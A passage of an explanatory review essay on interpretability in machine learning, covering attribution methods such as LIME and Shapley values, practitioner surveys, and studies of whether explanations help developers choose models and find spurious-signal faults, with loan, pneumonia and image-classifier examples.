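# Does interpretability help developers and decision-makers? Explanations during model development and after deployment

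## Who wants a model explained, and for what purpose?

Interpretability, or explainability, is the field of machine learning that studies how people can understand what a model does and why. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from data. A developer gives a training algorithm thousands of past cases and their outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs closely match those outcomes. The finished model then produces outputs for new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and online platforms use them to catch abusive posts. The adjusted numbers mostly mean nothing to a human reader, so a developer can establish that a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 without knowing what produced any one of those 90 answers.

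People want to close that gap for different reasons. Developers, who build, test or maintain a model, want to choose between versions of it and find its mistakes. Decision-makers, such as doctors and loan officers, make the final decision and want to know whether to follow the model's recommendation. The person affected by that decision may want a reason for it or a way to change it.

### Four people and one loan model

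Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. For each new applicant, the model takes in income, existing debt and a few dozen other features, or items of input, and produces a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a better chance of repayment. The bank lends at 70 or above, though a loan officer may overrule the score. One applicant scores 65, and the officer turns her down.

The developer wants to know whether the model's accuracy depends on a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Perhaps one of a lender's branches used its own application form during a good year for borrowers, so the form number now predicts repayment. A test on old loans will not reveal this, because the form number predicts repayment there too. A developer who sees the form number near the top of a list of influential features can remove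 it and retrain the model.

The loan officer cannot retrain the model. He has one applicant and one score, and he needs some sign of whether that score is wrong. He may have other motives too. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed the head of AI at a bank that lends to businesses, who said that its representatives want to grant more loans and so look for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. An explanation could serve that sales aim well without making any lending decision more accurate.

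An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why, and usually what she could do differently. She may also think the refusal is a mistake. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that she needs to see some justification for the refusal before she can contest it. In many countries, she has some legal claim to one.

An auditor checks the model against law, regulation or the bank's own policy, and decides whether the bank may use it. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), financial firms said that all their models must pass an internal audit, and that they wanted explanations as evidence that a model is sound. One check they had in mind was a sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the output moves when an input changes slightly. A model whose score shifts by 20 points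 for an extra $10 of income is unstable, even if it is accurate on average.

These interests can conflict. The applicant would like a detailed explanation, but past borrowers, whose records were used to train the model, would prefer a vague one because detail might expose their files. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues they worried that explanations can leak information about the model or its training data.

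### Kinds of explanation

The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read directly. An obvious example is a printed scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. Short rule lists and small decision trees also qualify. However, Hong and colleagues note that a linear model with a great many variables, or a rule list with many conditions, can be too complex for a person to follow even though it is transparent in principle.

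A model that is too complex to read can only be explained post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces an account of its behaviour after training. For large language models there is usually no alternative. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that nobody has a version of them that is readable by design. A post hoc explanation can be global, describing the model as a whole, or local, describing its output for one case.

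Feature attribution is the most common kind of local explanation. It scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction, so a model with 40 features yields 40 scores, some positive and some negative. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap that marks the regions with the most influence on the output.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. The refused applicant might learn that with $5,000 more income she would have got the loan. Bhatt and colleagues write the search for such a statement as a small optimisation problem. Let x be her application, f the model's decision and d a measure of distance between applications. The method looks for the application c that

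minimises d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

The choice of counterfactual depends heavily on d. Someone has to decide whether a $5,000 change in income is larger or smaller than closing one credit card, and mathematics does not settle that. Someone also has to decide which features may change, because a counterfactual in which the applicant is ten years younger can describe the model perfectly and still be of no use to her. One organisation in the interviews, which worked on applications for Medicare (American public health insurance), gave domain experts an interface for ruling out such changes.

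The simplest form of explanation by similar examples shows the officer the past applicants who most resemble this one and how their loans turned out. A more ambitious form identifies the training records that most influenced the model's output. The usual tool, an influence function, estimates how much the model's error on one case would change if a given training record counted for slightly more. An insurer that spoke to Bhatt and colleagues hoped to use it to show customers which past drivers had influenced their premium. The calculation took too long for a live service, and when the firm let it finish, many of the influential drivers were outliers who affected every customer's premium but did not resemble other drivers.

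All the post hoc kinds raise the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what determined the model's output. A scorecard is faithful by construction, because the explanation is the model. But if the form number determined the applicant's score and a post hoc explanation lists income and debt, the explanation is false, even though the officer will find it entirely sensible.

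Faithfulness is hard to test. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention three tests for heatmaps: scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes, alter the supposedly important inputs and see whether the output changes, or retrain the model without those inputs and see whether accuracy falls. Each test captures a different idea of faithfulness, and the same explanation method can pass one and fail another.

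### How attribution methods arrive at their numbers

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, rests on the fact that a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. To explain the score of 65, it makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and records the scores. It gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the original. Then it fits a simple model, typically a linear one with only a few features, to those weighted results. The coefficients of this small model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

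L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g reproduces the complex model f, π sets how quickly the weight of a copy falls off with distance, and Ω is a penalty for complexity in g.

LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on nearly any model. But it relies on randomly altered copies of the input, and there is no natural way to measure how close a copy is to the original when one feature is in dollars and another counts missed payments. A data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that he got very different results from one run to the next. A firm that explains credit models for financial institutions complained to Bhatt and colleagues that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. The second complaint is weaker evidence against LIME, because a model with a real fault ought to produce explanations that clash with intuition, and finding them is a major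 purpose of explaining a model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In the application to models, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, made them practical and popular. For a model with a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

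φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over every subset S of N that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are available. (Software commonly fills in the missing ones with values from a reference group of applicants and averages the results.) The second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight: the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an average, over every order in which the features could arrive, of the difference that one feature makes on arrival.

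A simple example uses only two of the refused applicant's features, income and debt. The score is 50 when neither is known, 60 when only income is known, 45 when only debt is known, and 65 when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 65 − 60 = +5 |
| Debt, then income | 65 − 45 = +20 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +15 | 0 |

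Income gets 15 and debt gets 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the starting score and the final score, here 65 − 50 = 15. The 0 is easy to misread, because debt does change the score in both rows, once up and once down, and the two changes cancel. The average hides an interaction, an effect that the two features have together but neither has alone. Its size is 65 − 60 − 45 + 50 = 10 points. The Shapley method gives half of these points to each feature, which raises income from 10 to 15 and debt from −5 to 0.

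A developer who took the 0 to mean that the model ignores debt would be wrong, because removing the debt figure from this file while keeping the income would lower the score from 65 to 60. The 0 wouldn't help the applicant either. To find out whether she would gain by paying off her debt, she would need the score for an application with a different debt figure, which is not among the four scores.

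Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues about having 60 features, which makes more than a billion billion subsets. Practical tools therefore give developers estimates, for instance by sampling subsets at random or fitting a weighted regression.

### From choosing a model to monitoring it

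Interpretability work starts before a model exists. The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed described going through the available data item by item with business analysts, asking which features made sense as predictors of repayment. In heavily regulated industries, some developers also write a document with the auditors at this stage, explaining what each feature means and why using it is legal.

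The bank next selects a model from several candidates, perhaps trained on different features or with different settings. Two of them may be equally accurate but rely on different evidence, and an explanation can help a developer choose the one that relies on income over the one that relies on form numbers. Many of the practitioners called comparing models essential to their work, but they had no established method or common set of tools for it.

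During testing, developers collect cases where they know how the model should behave and unusual cases where it might fail, then use attributions to investigate surprising results. They also ask subject experts, whom Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", to look for relationships that make no sense. The head of one consultancy said that the top features on a list tend to be banal and that he found it more useful to look at the fifth or sixth. Bhatt and colleagues describe a lending arrangement in which risk analysts reviewed Shapley explanations before launch to check whether the model used the features a person would use. The auditor's approval also belongs at this stage, because after release a fault would deny loans to real applicants.

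After a model is released, its explanations have a new audience. They accompany individual decisions, whereas during development they mainly informed changes to the model. A loan officer most wants an explanation when his own judgement differs from the score, and an applicant wants one when the loan is refused. Both need something they can absorb in a few minutes without training in statistics, a tighter limit than any developer faces.

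Developers return to work on the model when monitoring reveals a problem. As applicants change and wages rise, the data flowing into the model drift away from the data used to train it. One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could already measure how far each feature had drifted, and wanted to match this with how much each feature mattered to the model. Developers can put off dealing with a large drift in a feature that barely affects the score. The fault may also lie outside the model. An engineer told Hong and colleagues how laborious it was to work out whether a bad result came from the model or from the software around it, in a case where a colleague had reused an old set of parameters. No attribution method will find such a fault unless somebody thinks to look beyond the model. Once the developers have repaired the model, they must return to the selection stage and compare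 the new version with the old one.

### Who has used explanations in practice

In 2020 the main users of model explanations were developers. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest had some experience of deployment. Of the eight deployments in their table, five served machine-learning engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight served the people affected by the model's decisions. Six used feature attribution.

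The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often conflicted with domain experts' views, some reflected spurious signals, some took too long to compute, and some might have compromised privacy. In the lending arrangement with the risk analysts, customer-support staff could tell a customer what percentage of a decision each feature accounted for. In that format, the applicant with Shapley values of 15 and 0 would learn that income accounted for 100% of her score.

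Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who reported using explanations to win over coworkers. A model needs the approval of managers, lawyers and compliance staff, and many interviewees said that persuading these people often took priority over understanding the model themselves. This is risky because a persuasive explanation may not accurately describe how the model works.

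Both studies describe past practice, and neither used a random sample. Bhatt and colleagues drew mostly on members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, and their table includes only selected cases. Hong and colleagues recruited acquaintances, then people those acquaintances referred. The studies show how some people used explanations but provide little evidence of how common those uses were.

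More recent work suggests that the practice has become routine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In studies from before 2022, staff often improvised their interpretability work with little guidance. Studies since 2023 more often describe formal requirements, internal audits and staff whose job includes designing explanations. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Together, the studies provide good evidence that companies have organised the work, but hardly any that it improves their models or decisions.

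The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because they had bought it from someone else.

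The kinds of models firms use have since changed. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of reported uses. In the next survey, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The two figures measure slightly different things, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the group of responding firms also changed, but the shift toward generative AI is hard to doubt.

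A list of 40 feature scores suits a loan model much better than it suits a model that writes paragraphs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that, at meetings the Bank held in late 2025, several firms said it was no longer workable to check the most complex systems by understanding how their inputs lead to their outputs, and some wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead. Meanwhile, researchers have built tools, used mainly by developers, that read a language model's internal activations.

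Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of post hoc explanation methods about a recent project. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results mostly describe researchers. Their audiences were mainly technical. Respondents could choose more than one audience, and 62% had produced explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields, and 29% for non-experts. Over half wanted to debug or improve a model, while 9% mentioned compliance with regulations.

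Of the respondents, 44% said that explanations had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. However, 44% said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12% had run a user study. I would not put much weight on these favorable answers, because so few respondents had a way to find out if they were wrong.

### Judging an explanation by its task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue for a stricter standard for evaluating explanations. They reason that people need explanations when they cannot fully quantify what they want from a model. A bank can measure its model's accuracy on past loans, but it cannot completely measure fairness, safety or freedom from spurious signals, so people inspect the model's reasoning to check what the measurements leave out. An explanation should therefore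 be evaluated by whether it serves the purpose it is needed for.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how directly they test whether an explanation helps in practice. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications. In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary volunteers do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formula, for example by how few features it mentions. The second and third levels are legitimate substitutes for the first, provided that somebody has shown that good results on them go with good results on the real task.

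Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that this link is usually missing. They had a language model classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and its labels matched their own in 88% of 25 checks. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11% claimed a user study. The Shapley example shows why a formula alone is weak support. In the table by Bhatt and colleagues, completeness was the criterion for judging explanations in all three deployments that served people other than engineers. For Shapley values, completeness means that the contributions add up to the change in the score, and the values 15 and 0 meet that criterion exactly.

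Experiments with experts are slow and expensive, and an early idea may deserve development before anyone can afford one. Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt research that studies the inside of a model purely to understand it. But neither point justifies skipping these experiments when a method's promoters say that it makes developers or loan officers better at their jobs.

The bank can test the developer's explanation of the loan model by planting a fault, such as the form number, and comparing how many developers find it with and without the explanation. To test the officer's explanation, the bank can take old applications whose outcomes it already knows, show some officers the score alone and others the score with an explanation, and compare their decisions, including how often they follow a wrong score. The test of the applicant's explanation is whether she can use it to make a change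 that gets her the loan or to show that the bank made a mistake.

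## Do explanations help developers compare and tune models?

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data, cases set aside from training. This works only if the held-out cases resemble the cases the model will be used on later. On the bank's old loans, a model that relies on the form number can match or beat one that relies on income, then do worse on next year's applicants.

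In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately created pairs of models for which validation accuracy could not show which was better. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. They then trained pairs of random forests (models that combine many decision trees) until they had pairs whose accuracy was within 0.1% on validation data but differed by at least 5% on test data.

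A computer program simulated the developer. It processed explanations of a few reviews, marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. It chose correctly more often with LIME than with the other explanation methods. But the program was told in advance which features were artificial, whereas a real developer has to judge which features are bad.

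### Two classifiers for religious text

To see whether people could do this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a copy with many of the words that wouldn't help classify other texts removed, such as those in message headers. The researchers then tested both on web pages about the two subjects.

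| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the newsgroup figures would pick the wrong classifier. One misleading word was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw up to six posts, with up to six influential words for each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were four settings, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a cruder method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and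 the posts were either random or selected to cover as many of the important words as possible.

In all four settings, most people chose the cleaned classifier. *Why should I trust you?* (2016), a blog summary of the paper, reports that 89% did so with LIME and selected posts.

Every participant in the experiment saw explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Measuring that would require a comparison group who saw only the posts and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues instead compare their participants with the rule "pick the higher held-out accuracy", but they designed the experiment so that this rule picks the wrong classifier, and even a random choice would be right half the time. People without explanations might have struggled, since participants in an earlier study by Groce and colleagues looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and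 did not notice the problem.

Testing on fresh data is a strong alternative to using explanations. The two classifiers' scores on the web pages differed by almost 12 points, and nobody had to read an explanation to see the difference. Explanations are more useful when such data would be hard to collect or when the conditions of use do not exist yet.

The bad words were also common enough to turn up in a small sample. Six random posts have about a 77% chance of including at least one with "Posting". Idahl, Lyu and colleagues created a rarer fault in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021). They removed every negative film review that contained the word "movie", which turned the word into a sign of praise. Accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing, but fewer than 3.3% of reviews were affected. A developer who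 read six random explanations would have less than a one in five chance of seeing the word.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

The best-known case of developers choosing a model for its readability comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

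Another model in the project, less accurate but made of readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent these patients home without that care.

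The developers reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma by removing the feature or retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing, which worried them. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression, where asthma had a single weight that they could change by hand, and accepted the loss in accuracy.

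Ordinary validation would have made the asthma pattern look good, because the held-out patients had received intensive care too. In a talk, Caruana (2022) noted that such a model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. A developer could have looked for the pattern in the network with less work by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a sample of patients, checking how the predicted risk changed, and repeating this for every feature. That check would have exposed the asthma effect if the network had learned it, although it can miss effects that depend on several features at once.

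Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, which a developer can view as a graph. Each of the model's ten fᵢⱼ terms is a heatmap for a pair of features. The age curve runs from about −0.25 below age 50 to 0.35 at age 85. If all other features are equal and the pair terms are ignored, an 85-year-old's odds of dying are about 1.8 times those of a patient under 50.

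This model had an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again, and a developer could remove it by setting its graph to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s project had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern, but the rule-based model had produced no rule to alert them to it.

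A developer who spots a bad curve still has to work out the right one. The records contain little about asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so a doctor has to judge how far to raise the risk. Setting the effect of asthma to zero is easy, but zero is probably too low. The case is good evidence that a readable model lets developers find and edit a dangerous effect, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether patients would do better under the edited model.

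### Dropping, improving and penalising features

Developers usually decide whether to keep a feature by ablation, which means removing it, retraining the model and checking whether validation accuracy falls. This works well for redundant features. If two columns both record income, dropping one will barely lower accuracy, and the developer can discover that without an explanation.

Ablation misleads developers about leaking features, which carry information about the answer that will be missing in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis the model had to predict. Removing the ID would lower validation accuracy, so a developer relying on ablation would keep it. A developer who saw "patient ID" at the top of a list of attributions would know to remove it.

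The researchers also tested whether non-experts could do this kind of cleaning. Ten Mechanical Turk workers saw LIME explanations for the worse newsgroup classifier and marked the words it should ignore. The researchers retrained a classifier for each worker, showed each new classifier to five more people, and repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which no worker had seen. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. This is a real gain over ordinary validation, which would have favored keeping the headers because they raise accuracy on the newsgroup posts. However, nobody cleaned the data using a plain list of common words, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needed LIME.

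Explanations can also suggest which features deserve more work. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar recalls a competition to forecast water supply, where snow in the surrounding mountains ranked highest in feature importance. He tried other sources of snow data, and the forecasts improved. The ranking saved him from spending time on minor features. But ablation might have produced a similar ranking, and a hydrologist might have suggested snow without seeing any ranking.

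A developer who has two models can examine where they differ. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, developed with engineers at Uber, that finds the cases one model gets right and another gets wrong, then shows which features distinguish them. This gives more guidance than two accuracy figures, which don't show what kinds of error each model makes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a distinguishing feature may have no causal connection with the errors. The developer still has to change the model, retrain it and test it.

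Deleting a feature is impossible when the misleading signal is part of an image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), proposed penalising the model's attributions during training instead. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ (Aᵢ gᵢ)².

Here gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly. A person sets Aᵢ to 1 for inputs known to be irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still reduce the model's prediction error, but it also penalizes the model for using the marked inputs.

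In one test, Ross and his co-authors used Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with grey squares added. Idahl and colleagues explain that the shade of each square depends on the correct digit, so a model can learn the shade and ignore the handwriting. Ross and his co-authors reported that their penalties produced models that generalised much better when test conditions differed from training. Validation on images like those used in training could not have led to this improvement, because the shade predicts the digit there too. But someone must first know about the squares and mark them. A small gradient also guarantees only that small changes in shade have little effect, so a model might still respond to a large one.

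### Starting with a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid much of this repair work. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model. A simple explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

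Rudin's other main argument, about accuracy, is that a limited dataset often allows many different models to perform about equally well. She expects a large set of good models to include a simple one, at least when the data are a table of meaningful features. She adds that developers who understand a model can improve the data and train a better version. A small example is the pneumonia model, whose heart-rate curve had an odd shape. Caruana and colleagues discovered that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had treated that range as normal and left it out.

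Using a readable model can reduce accuracy. In the pneumonia project, choosing logistic regression over the neural network lowered AUC by 0.09 on one dataset, and a less accurate model also puts patients at risk. A readable model can also be too large to read in full. When Caruana and colleagues applied their additive model to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features, there were too many terms to go through, so they examined the predictions for three patients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that people can answer only certain questions about a model by reading it, even if it was built to be readable. They want researchers to test interpretability methods on specific tasks before claiming that the methods help, and I think readable models should be tested too.

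Recent work on tabular data offers some support for both sides. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, invent models that other AI agents could read. To score readability, they gave GPT-4o only a model's printed description and asked it 157 questions, such as what the model would predict for a particular input. The score is the share answered correctly. They measured predictive performance by average rank among 483 models on 65 datasets, where a lower rank is better.

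| Model | Readability score | Average rank, as a share of the 483 models |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, an additive model written by an agent | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The most readable of the existing models, including ordinary linear regression at 0.69, had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. The existing models therefore showed a clear trade-off, and the agents avoided most of it. That supports Rudin's expectation that good simple models exist, though finding them took a long automated search.

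These ranks don't show the size of the errors, and the agents themselves produced 467 of the 483 models. The datasets were also small, with at most 1,000 rows and 50 features each. Singh and colleagues also found that AI agents that could use the new models scored 8% to 73% higher on a data-analysis benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o, than agents with standard tools. People may find the same models harder to read than GPT-4o did. It makes sense for a developer with tabular data to train a readable model alongside the black box and compare their accuracy before rejecting the readable one.

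### When the explanations disagree

A developer who uses attributions to compare black-box models also has to choose an attribution method, because different methods can give different answers about the same model. Suppose the bank has two models that give an applicant the same score, 70, and wants the one that relies less on the form number. It can use Shapley values, or remove the form number and see how far the score drops.

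| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature known | 50 | 50 |
| Score with income only | 60 | 66 |
| Score with form number only | 50 | 64 |
| Score with both | 70 | 70 |
| Shapley value of form number | 5 | 9 |
| Drop when form number is removed | 10 | 4 |

Model A looks better on Shapley values, but model B looks better when the test is to remove the form number and measure the change in score. Both calculations are correct. In model B, income and the form number overlap, so removing the form number while keeping income hardly changes the score. The Shapley value also counts the order in which the form number is added before income, where it raises the score by 14 points.

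In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanations conflict and how people deal with it. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues call for evaluation measures that would help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that explanations from a single method, LIME, are also uncertain, so a developer should repeat the run before treating a difference between two models as real.

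*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and letting the developer adjust how much they agree. This would make comparisons less dependent on the choice of method. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about what drives the output, so agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. The bank would learn more by retraining both models without the form number and testing them on applications from a branch that never used the form.

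## Do explanations help developers find faults in a model?

A bank will only think of retraining its model without the form number if it already suspects that the form number is a problem. A developer with no such suspicion can't tell from a good validation score whether anything is wrong with the model. Many researchers expect explanations to help here, and three image studies made this use of explanations famous. The studies differ in how much the investigators knew beforehand.

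### Snow, source tags and hospital markers

In *Why should I trust you?*, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model classified an animal as a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations for the same ten pictures.

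| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experimenters knew about the snow from the start, and 12 students worked it out without explanations. The ten pictures included both revealing mistakes. Because the same students answered twice, some of the improvement may come from looking again, or from guessing that a repeated question means something is wrong. A second group who looked twice without explanations would have shown how much. Idahl and colleagues object that debugging experiments often show people only examples that contain the fault, which assumes that somebody has already picked the ideal examples.

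The second case was a real discovery. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers that were both good at recognising horses in a public set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a score, with the scores adding up to the output.

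The heatmap for one classifier, a neural network, covered the horse and rider, but the heatmap for the other, an older type of model, covered the bottom left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out made the older model much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

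Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search. Their program computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. This revealed that the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, based some aeroplane predictions on the borders of the picture. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this reliance on the borders when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the model's output.

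The aeroplane fault is good evidence that explanations can reveal faults nobody was looking for. However, the people who found it had invented the search method. A developer would also want to know how many odd-looking groups turn out to be harmless, which a few striking examples can't show.

In the third case, the investigators had reason to suspect a fault before they made any heatmaps. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several published models had learned from X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis. They trained a similar model on 408 positive X-rays, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The model lost half of its predictive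 performance when tested on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

An ordinary test had shown that something was wrong, and the heatmaps helped identify the problem. They often highlighted the markers that distinguish a patient's left from right, along with arrows and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays, the model's predictions changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

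Testing at a new hospital wouldn't have exposed every shortcut. Patients' positions differed between the positive and negative X-rays in both the American-based data and the Spanish data, so a model that relied on position could keep some of the accuracy it gained from that shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data isn't enough by itself.

A developer can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", models that each check for one specific shortcut. If a detective can tell positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives picked up differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can only find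 shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

### Which faults show up in a heatmap

Spurious signals are only one kind of fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model receives in use. They created examples of each and checked whether feature attributions changed in a way that would reveal the fault.

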